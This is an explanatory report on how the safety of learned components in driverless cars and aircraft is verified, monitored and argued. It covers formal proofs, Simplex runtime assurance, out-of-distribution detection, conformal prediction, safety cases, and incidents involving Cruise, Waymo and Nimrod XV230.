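An example in the 2026 competition gives part of such a proof for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can list every image the camera might record from a given position, so a second network generates the images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier must prove that the steering command stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula. The best tools proved this in 59 of 60 cases and disproved it in the other.

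Engineers can then use the formula in place of the network. In a simplified version that ignores heading, suppose that an aircraft p metres from the centre line moves back towards it by 0.6p metres at each step, give or take 0.1. Its next offset is between 0.4p − 0.1 and 0.4p + 0.1. If it starts within 2 metres of the line, it is within 0.9 metres after one step. This proves that it stays within 2 metres however long it taxis, which no amount of testing could establish.

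The conclusion holds only under its assumptions. A gust that pushes the aircraft more than 1.1 metres sideways in one step could take it out of the band. The aircraft must also respond to steering as the formula predicts, which it may not do on ice. The hardest assumption to check is that the second network can generate every image the camera might record. If that network was trained only on pictures of dry taxiways, the proof does not apply to reflections on a wet one.

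Newer work, such as *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), uses world models, which are learned models of how a scene changes as the system acts. Engineers still need separate evidence that these models match reality.

### Defining a pedestrian

ACAS Xu's network receives distances and angles, so a verifier can check what it does when another aircraft is directly ahead. A driverless car's camera network receives pixels, so to prove that the car will never hit a pedestrian, engineers would have to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian in its path. Nobody has such a definition, and a faster verifier would not provide one. If a computer could apply such a definition quickly, the car could use it instead of the network. Farrell and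 colleagues give avoiding collisions with pedestrians as an example of a property that is difficult even to define, and they call for new languages to specify what perception should do.

Engineers can partly avoid this problem by defining a pedestrian more narrowly, for example as anything a particular simulator draws from its models of people. SMIRK's simulator had eight human figures, so a proof about SMIRK's network could in principle cover every upright pose of those figures at every distance, but it would not cover a person lying on the road.

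Engineers can also divide the problem, as Farrell and colleagues recommend, by stating what each component assumes and what it guarantees. For example, they might prove that the planner and brakes avoid a pedestrian whenever the perception system reports the person's position to within half a metre. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety similarly takes the positions of other road users as given. Testers then have to measure how often perception meets the half-metre limit. If it fails in one encounter in 1,000, the proof does not apply to that encounter, so the safety case for the whole car still depends on the test results for perception.

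Proof is most useful where a component's inputs already have a physical meaning, as in many small controllers, planners and runtime monitors. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes controllers with only a few fully connected layers as relatively straightforward to verify. Such proofs could also fill part of the gap in aviation's approval process, where engineers cannot trace requirements into a network's weights. Regulators want evidence that a network does nothing unintended, so the aerospace company Collins Aerospace supplied the competition's questions about estimates of the remaining life of aircraft parts. One kind tests whether the estimate moves in the right direction as the sensor readings change. Engineers can state that requirement exactly, and each of the 17 counterexamples gives them a specific fault to correct.

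## Can monitoring catch what design and testing missed?

A network that is too large to verify can still control a car or an aircraft if a smaller, verified component can override it. Engineers call this runtime assurance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. A high-performance controller operates the system but is not guaranteed to keep it safe. A high-assurance controller performs less well but keeps the system safe. A decision module checks the system's state and the first controller's proposed actions, and switches to the second controller before the system becomes unsafe. Engineers certify only the decision module and the high-assurance controller in advance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) predicts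 that such designs will become more important as controllers come to include machine learning.

Suppose a network drives a car at a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and the reserve controller can brake at 5 m/s². Ten times a second, the decision module calculates how far the car would travel if the network kept control for another 0.1 seconds, the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond and the car then braked to a stop. That distance is 15 × 0.4 + 15² / (2 × 5), or 28.5 metres. The network can stay in control while the gap is larger than that, and nobody has to understand how it chooses its actions. When the gap shrinks to 28.5 metres, the reserve controller brakes.

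### What the override needs

The decision module needs a limit it can compute. Stopping distance is easy to compute, but no formula gives the point at which a pedestrian at the kerb becomes likely to step out. The module also needs correct measurements. If it takes the gap from the same camera network that failed to detect the lorry, it will calculate that the road is clear. Running a second copy of the network does not solve this, because learned components tend to share faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the architecture to perception, therefore favours different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. For example, a simple lidar check can detect a solid object ahead without recognising what it is.

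The override must also come early enough. If the module in the example switched at 25 metres instead of 28.5, the car would hit the lorry at about 16 km/h. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) also points out that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the safety controller execute correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of the underlying operating system could remove the protection.

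The fallback must also be safe. If the car brakes hard to avoid the lorry ahead, a lorry close behind may hit it, and on ice the car may not be able to decelerate at 5 m/s².

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that calculates this manoeuvre during flight. In each cycle, the reserve controller proposes a series of commands. The decision module works out where the aircraft would go if it carried out the main controller's next command and then that series. If the whole path is safe, the main controller keeps control and the module stores the series. If not, the aircraft follows the last stored series, which has already passed the check.

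Engineers therefore don't have to verify the reserve controller beforehand, which can also be a neural network. In a simulated case study with groups of F-16 fighters, the method provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The proof depends on the model of how the aircraft move and on knowing where they are. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this approach with the older one, in which engineers put most of the verification effort into the safety controller and the switching logic.

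### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can state limits for distances and speeds, but a camera network can also fail because an image differs from those it was trained on. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The network may also have failed to learn another sign because of how the developers set up the training. A detector that only measures how closely an image resembles the training data can miss this last case, because the resemblance may be close.

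The main families of method differ in what they measure.

| Method | Sign that an input is unfamiliar | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network confidence | The network gives no class a high probability | A network can be confident and wrong |
| Distance or density | The input lies far from the training examples, or where they are sparse | Often works poorly on large or complex data |
| Reconstruction | A model trained to compress and rebuild familiar inputs rebuilds this one badly | Unfamiliar examples in the training data spoil it |
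| Trained detector | The input resembles examples that people labelled as unfamiliar | People have to supply those examples |

Developers can build the detector into the network or add a separate one. A built-in detector needs less computation, but its performance depends on that of the network it checks. A separate detector provides a more independent check.

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, uses the reconstruction method. If an image fails the check, SMIRK does not brake, which prevents some ghost braking and leaves the decision to the driver. A driverless car that responded the same way could keep driving towards a pedestrian whose unusual costume made the image fail the check. The right fallback therefore depends on whether someone else can act.

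Every detector produces a score, and developers choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. As in SMIRK's pedestrian detection, this choice trades misses against false alarms. Hodge and colleagues want requirements to state both rates instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". For instance, a requirement could set the maximum false-alarm rate allowed when the detector catches a given share of unfamiliar inputs.

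A detector's measured performance may not hold up in use. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 detection algorithms in which errors in the training labels clearly reduced performance, by amounts that were hard to predict. Many could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified. Most methods also assess each input alone and ignore how a scene develops over time. And if a city opens a bus lane to all traffic without repainting it, the correct behaviour changes while the images stay the same, so a detector that examines only images cannot detect the change.

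### Mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. In a million frames, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar frames and 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, would be real.

At ten frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate would give the car 1,800 false alarms an hour. It could not stop or ask a person about each one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, but a threshold that strict would miss more unfamiliar frames.

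Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car responds. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so whatever triggers a false alarm in one will probably trigger it in the next, just as SMIRK's missed detections clustered. Five false alarms in succession will therefore probably occur more often than once in about 90 hours of driving, the rate expected if they were independent. A milder response to doubtful alarms helps more. The car can slow slightly, as long as it reserves hard braking for stronger evidence.

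### Answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, lets a network give several answers when it is unsure and guarantees how often the correct one is among them. Developers set aside n labelled examples that the network did not train on. For each, they calculate a score, which is one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. They then choose an acceptable error rate α (alpha) and find the score in position

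k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

counting from the smallest. For a new image, the output includes every class whose score is no higher than this one. The correct class will then be in the output with probability at least 1 − α.

With 999 examples and an error rate of 5%, k is 950. If the 950th score is 0.8, the output includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. Burton and colleagues described a network that gave an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one frame and 26% in the next, where "road sign" had a higher probability. The output would be "pedestrian" alone for the first frame and both "pedestrian" and "road sign" for the second, so the car could keep treating the object as a pedestrian.

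The guarantee holds because a new image from the same source as the 999 examples is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950. The network doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold, but a poor network produces longer lists of possible answers, which may be too long to be useful.

However, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 95% of the examples show daylight, where the output includes the correct class 97% of the time, and 5% show darkness, where it does so only 57% of the time. The average is 95%, which meets the guarantee. If the car then moves to a service that drives half its distance at night, the average falls to 77%. The guarantee no longer applies because the new images come from a different distribution than the examples. Developers can give the night examples more weight if they know the new mix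 of conditions. Other versions of the method adjust the threshold after each error, but a car on the road seldom learns the correct answer promptly.

Like testing, monitoring needs a great deal of data when the error rate must be very low. To promise no more than one error in a million without listing every possible class, developers need at least 999,999 labelled examples.

### When the fallback does the harm

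A driverless car's usual fallback is a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the side of the road. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that trying to reach one can be more dangerous than staying still. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their reports into one timeline.

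A woman was crossing the road against the signal. As she passed through the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the next lane, where a human driver hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the woman. |
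| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, apart from intermittent detections. |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, about 21 feet ahead. |
| −0.25 | The software commands steering and braking. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car stops, with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded driving mode. |
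| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

Cruise called the impact with the pedestrian unavoidable in its summary of the findings. Koopman reports that, according to Exponent's analysis, the car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

The worst decision was to pull over after the first stop. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), one subsystem detected collisions and chose whether the car would stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. The subsystem misclassified this one, so the car pulled over. A map error contributed, since the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera recorded her legs throughout, but the software never classified them.

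A much simpler monitor, a check on wheel slip, ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's movement, one wheel spun, and the check slowed the car to a halt. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The check didn't need to identify the cause because it compared a physical quantity with a limit. To choose correctly between staying and pulling over, the car needed a correct interpretation of the scene, which it did not have.

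Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving again. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote help and not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

Cruise changed the subsystem so that the car would have remained stopped in this crash. It estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test of 10 million miles would therefore have had a 37% to 90% chance of not revealing the fault. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations.

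### What Cruise left out

Monitoring by regulators depends on what companies report. By the morning after a Cruise robotaxi hit and dragged a pedestrian, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In briefings with officials that day, the company played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging aloud, and connection problems in three meetings probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA that day and out of a second report ten days after the crash, although the agency had received a copy of the full video. Journalists saw a clip that ended at the moment of impact.

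California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead them in the briefings. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

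Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that conducted the commissioned investigation had both Cruise and GM as clients, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

Because of this omission, anyone who relied on the written reports would have had no reason to examine the pull-over function, which was installed in 950 vehicles.

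### A fleet that stopped together

Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still. Many Waymo cars had the opposite problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, failing to move after a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and put traffic signals out of action.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But a car sometimes sent a request for staff to confirm that it could proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger one, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

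City officials cited Waymo's own count of nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One car can stop several times, so the number of stalled cars may be lower, though some accounts reported more than 1,500. People had to retrieve just over 60 cars, about 4% of the number of stops, so most cars eventually drove on, but some had done harm by then. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three cars obstructed emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

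Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Waiting was a defensible response to uncertainty for each car, but hundreds of cars waiting at once caused harm. If each of 1,000 cars had an independent 1% chance of being stuck at any moment, about ten would be stuck at a time, and there would almost never be more than 30. A power cut removes that independence because it gives every car in the area the same reason to wait. The cars also got in one another's way. According to an article from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, staff might have to free some cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

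### Where remote help runs out

Waymo's remote assistants answer specific questions from the cars, and the software can accept or reject their advice. They do not normally drive the cars or, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), watch them continuously. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a specialised team in the United States deals with crashes and emergency services, and only that team could move a stopped car.

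In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose this. Suppose each car sends one request an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds. The fleet then sends 50 requests a minute, which keeps 25 assistants busy. If a power cut raises the total to 200 a minute, 70 assistants can answer only 140, and the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request waits more than four minutes, and every waiting car adds to the traffic for other cars.

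Phone lines can also become overloaded. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). From July 2026, a state law required operators to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

Advice can be wrong as well as late. The same Senate report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information, although the companies had said their software would reject dangerous advice.

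Since the power cut, Waymo has found a way to alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars need not request confirmation from staff at dark signals. This shortens the queue of requests but removes a human check, so the cars must be able to cross those junctions safely on their own. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut without incident. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below about one in 2,300 crossings, if the crossings were independent. But staff had confirmed some of those crossings, so the record is weaker evidence that cars can cross safely without confirmation.

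A larger disaster could cut the connection. The San Francisco outage also affected mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Companies told the senator's office that a car will often pull over if it cannot reach its assistants in time. This assumes that it can find a clear place to stop without advice. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars might have to do this at once on damaged streets. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake.

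## How is the evidence put together into one argument?

Crash records, simulations, proofs and monitors each support a different statement about a car. Developers write a safety case to show how these statements together support the conclusion that the car is safe enough, and the new UN rules also require one. It consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can turn out false, such as "the network detects pedestrians at dusk". Evidence is a test result, a proof or a record. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim.

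Engineers often draw the case as a tree in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, each claim branches into smaller ones, and every branch should end in evidence. Separate boxes list the assumptions and the context, such as the roads and weather for which a claim is meant to hold. A reviewer can then look for claims without evidence and for assumptions that nobody has checked.

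### A safety case for SMIRK

Borg and colleagues published a full safety case for the network in SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake. The table shows one branch of a simplified version, with a broader claim about the whole car added at the top.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Within its operational design domain, the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians. | A hazard analysis that found two dangers, missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
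| The car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. | Claims about the radar, the network and the brakes |
| The network identifies pedestrians who are less than four seconds from a collision. | Measurable limits that stand in for "identifies" |
| The network finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and misses no more than 7% within 50 metres. | Claims about the data and the tests |
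| The images represent the roads and people in the operational design domain. | Checks of distances, positions, labels, age and sex |
| The network meets the limits on images that played no part in its training. | Results on 208,884 separate images |

The upper steps depend most on judgement. The first step holds only if the hazard analysis found every important danger, and a real car can also hit pedestrians in ways that an emergency brake does not prevent. Borg and colleagues took the 93% limit from an example in published guidance, not from a calculation of acceptable risk, and then checked in simulation that SMIRK worked with it.

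The test results also need careful reading, because SMIRK reduced false detections by a method that made it miss more pedestrians. On the separate images, the network produced 330 false detections within 80 metres, about twice the permitted number. SMIRK's anomaly detector, which rejects unfamiliar images, cut them to 23, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, or from about 0.2% to just over 3%. The system still passed because the limit was 7%.

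Nearly all the additional misses were images of men. Calculating from the published tables, the complete system missed about 9% of men within 50 metres, which would not have met the limit if the limit had applied to each group. Judging by the number of images, they show a single male figure, so his clothing may explain the misses. Another requirement, which sets no numerical threshold, is that the network must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The developers examined children separately as the most troublesome group. Their log of known errors lists distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not men.

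### From a crash rate to a miss rate

Safety cases often do not connect what the car must achieve to what the network must achieve. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a set of published templates. One claim is that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another is that a network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The templates do not explain how the second number affects the first.

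They show how to make the connection for a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h. A network finds the vehicle in lidar data ten times a second. From physics and simulation, they calculated that an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a crash in the worst case. The car's tracking software remembers the vehicle until the network has missed it nine times in a row. The network therefore has to miss it in at least 14 frames before a crash can happen. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the network misses the vehicle in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the probability of at least 14 misses is

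P = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The researchers measured p on real street scenes and raised it to the top of its 99% confidence interval.

| Scenes | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Chance of 14 or more misses in one approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
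| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 485 |

The researchers weighted each kind of scene by how common it is and found at most one crash in about 10,000 approaches. They assumed one approach every 500 metres, which makes at most one crash every 5,000 kilometres. American drivers have roughly one reported crash every 850,000 kilometres, so no regulator could accept a car based on this figure. The figure is deliberately pessimistic, however, because the researchers counted every set of 14 misses as a crash, even if the misses were spread over the whole approach.

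Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the calculated risk, although the network missed only three of the 67 vehicles in them. If its true miss rate in crowds is the measured 4.5%, the chance of 14 misses is about one in ten million. Most of the calculated risk therefore comes from having so few test frames, so the developers know where to test next.

Developers can also start from an acceptable crash rate and calculate the miss rate it allows. For one crash in a million approaches, the network may miss the vehicle in about 5.4% of frames; for one in a hundred million, about 3.7%. Such a small reduction in misses makes crashes a hundred times rarer because the formula treats misses as independent. Misses were not independent in SMIRK, and Salay and colleagues acknowledge that they are not independent for unusual vehicles, which their network may miss in every frame. If one stationary vehicle in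 10,000 were of a kind that the network never recognises, this alone could double the calculated risk.

The list of dangerous situations is also a matter of judgement. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a federal list of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of American cars and light trucks, and treating the other 0.6% as a remainder. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as cars driven by people. A list based on human drivers would be unlikely to include what happened when Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian.

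### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a procedure for building the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with a network that detects stop signs.

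| Stage | What developers must produce | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The safety requirements on the component, with descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and evidence that they preserve the original intent | An average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
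| 3. Data | Requirements on the data, reasons for them, three separate data sets and the results of checks | Remove German signs that Britain does not use, and add artificial images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Choose the model with the best balance of missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers did not use, and reasons why these data are demanding enough | Find how thick fog must be before the network fails |
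| 6. Deployment | Tests in the target system, a list of assumptions and a way to monitor them | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

Each stage adds its own branch to the safety case. If the network fails in fog at stage 5, the developers may have to return to stage 2 to revise the requirement and to stage 3 to collect more images.

The data must be relevant to the place of use, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. Images for the final verification need not be balanced, but they should contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than ordinary driving does. People outside the development team should collect these images, because developers who know the test images may adjust the network to suit them.

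AMLAS ensures that developers ask for a justification at each step, but it cannot guarantee that the justification is good. Average precision combines missed signs, false detections and position errors into one score, so a network might reach 0.90 and still miss more than 5% of frames. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that the chosen score rules this out. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled how to define precise measures for safety requirements or how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

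The method was developed for networks that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) add that producing the evidence is laborious and few tools exist to automate it.

### What the standards add

Three documents extend this work to the whole vehicle. UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes. The case must address each item unless the developer explains why it does not apply. The lists are meant to catch things a developer might overlook, such as a maintenance worker disconnecting a sensor. UL 4600 also requires independent assessment and measurements that continue after release.

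ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4. According to Chen and colleagues, it combines the principles of the two existing car safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and applies them to cars with no driver available to correct a mistake.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) explains that developers must trace each requirement on an AI system to a safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. They must also tell the team responsible for the surrounding system if the AI meets its requirements for only some inputs. Under this rule, SMIRK's developers would have to report the misses at the edge of the frame, and the team could then add a wider camera or lower the speed limit.

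None of the three gives a numerical pass mark for the network. Hawkins's example for ISO/PAS 8800 starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and ends with detection in 95% of frames. He leaves the first number to the vehicle analysis and does not show the calculation behind the second.

A universal pass mark would make little sense, because the same network can be safe in one car and dangerous in another. If the tracking software in Salay and colleagues' example stopped tracking a vehicle after four missed frames instead of nine, a crash could follow nine misses instead of 14. Nine misses would be about 900 times as likely as 14 in ordinary scenes. Standards could still require developers to publish the calculation linking the network's pass mark to the risk for people on the road. Someone also has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable, which no standard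 for building a safety case can do.

### Waymo's approach

Waymo has published more about its method than most companies. It divides hazards into three layers, covering the vehicle's hardware and architecture (such as a brake failure), its driving behaviour (such as misjudging a cyclist), and its operation in service (such as slow remote assistance). According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo sets acceptance criteria within these layers. It also carries out a "Case Credibility Assessment" to check whether the argument is reasonable and the evidence trustworthy.

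Before a release, reviewers have to predict how safely the new software will drive. Monitoring after the release shows whether it meets the measures on which they based their approval, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes. Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) describes criteria that reviewers can apply to a release, including predicted collision risk, performance in collision-avoidance tests and compliance with traffic rules.

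Outsiders can read about the method but can't inspect the finished safety case. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) notes, in a discussion that includes Waymo, that developers do not disclose their specific requirements for starting road tests or removing the safety driver, and do not publish their release documents. Waymo does publish crash data, which outsiders can compare with data on human drivers. But they can't check the assumptions that led Waymo to expect those crash results, such as how many requests for help its staff were expected to handle at once during a power cut.

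### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably caught fire on a hot pipe. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

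Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. The people preparing the safety case treated it largely as paperwork to confirm that assumption. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about another 30% "unclassified", yet the project was declared complete.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, regards this as a general weakness of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it is not. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. SMIRK's developers published their unfavourable results, but the overall pass gave them little reason to ask who the extra missed pedestrians were.

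Putting a number on confidence does not remove this bias. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure of each of the 34 items of evidence and documentation that AMLAS required for SMIRK, and the case needs all of them to be sound. If errors in the items are independent, the reviewer should be 71% sure of the whole case. If the reviewer doesn't know how the errors are related, that figure could be as low as 66%. Both figures depend on the 99%, which is the reviewer's judgement. In 2017, two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that they can give implausible results.

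One alternative is to count reasons for doubt. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that developers have identified ten and resolved nine. The notation does not show how much confidence each resolved doubt adds, or whether the remaining one is trivial or as serious as a possible fuel leak next to a hot pipe.

### Recording the doubts

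Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to such criticism with *Assurance 2.0* (2020), in which developers systematically look for reasons why their own case might be wrong. The developers record these reasons, called defeaters, in the safety case next to the claims they threaten. A defeater for SMIRK might be "the system may miss some groups of people much more often than others". The developers would have to refute it with evidence, change the system, or record it as a remaining doubt that someone must accept before release. To refute this defeater, they would have had to calculate the miss rate for each group and would have found the problem with men.

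The method still depends on which doubts people think of and how honestly they treat them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as a possible defeater, but the person who has to rule it out may be the biased one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds that Assurance 2.0 also leaves developers to set the thresholds for when a remaining doubt is small enough to accept. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby themselves argue that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

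Chen and colleagues, who build on the method, still list confirmation bias and how to handle remaining doubts among its unsolved problems. Much of the published support consists of worked examples, which show that engineers can use the method but not that it finds more dangers than an ordinary safety case.

Independent assessors might raise doubts that the developers overlook, but only if they check the evidence. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave found had wrongly supported BAE Systems' work without properly checking the reports. An assessor therefore needs enough time and expertise to examine the evidence, and must be able to refuse approval without losing the client. The shortage of qualified assessors that Locherer and colleagues expect would make this harder.

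### Checking the case in service

Developers can also test the safety case once the car is in use. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each tied to a claim in the case. If a measurement crosses its limit, the claim no longer has adequate support, even if nobody has been hurt.

If a system like SMIRK went into use, its developers could set a 2% limit on the share of pedestrians who appear at the edge of the frame. That share was 0.6% in testing. On a street where the true share was 5%, about 50 of the first 1,000 pedestrians would be at the edge, compared with six at the rate in testing. The developers would then know that the overall test result did not apply there, long before there were enough crashes to show it. But they would need another sensor, or people reviewing the recordings, to count the pedestrians the network missed.

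There is some evidence that checks in service find dangers missed during design. Paterson and colleagues report that developers applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, a hazard emerged that the original analysis had not included. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The developers went back to the hazard analysis from the first stage.

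An indicator can give a warning only if the assumption starts to fail before the failure causes serious harm. Waymo could have measured how long its cars waited for staff to respond at junctions where the traffic lights were out, but this indicator might have stayed within its limit in every power cut before the one in December 2025. To find the weakness sooner, Waymo would have had to simulate a power cut large enough to overload its staff.

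## What has happened where driverless cars operate?

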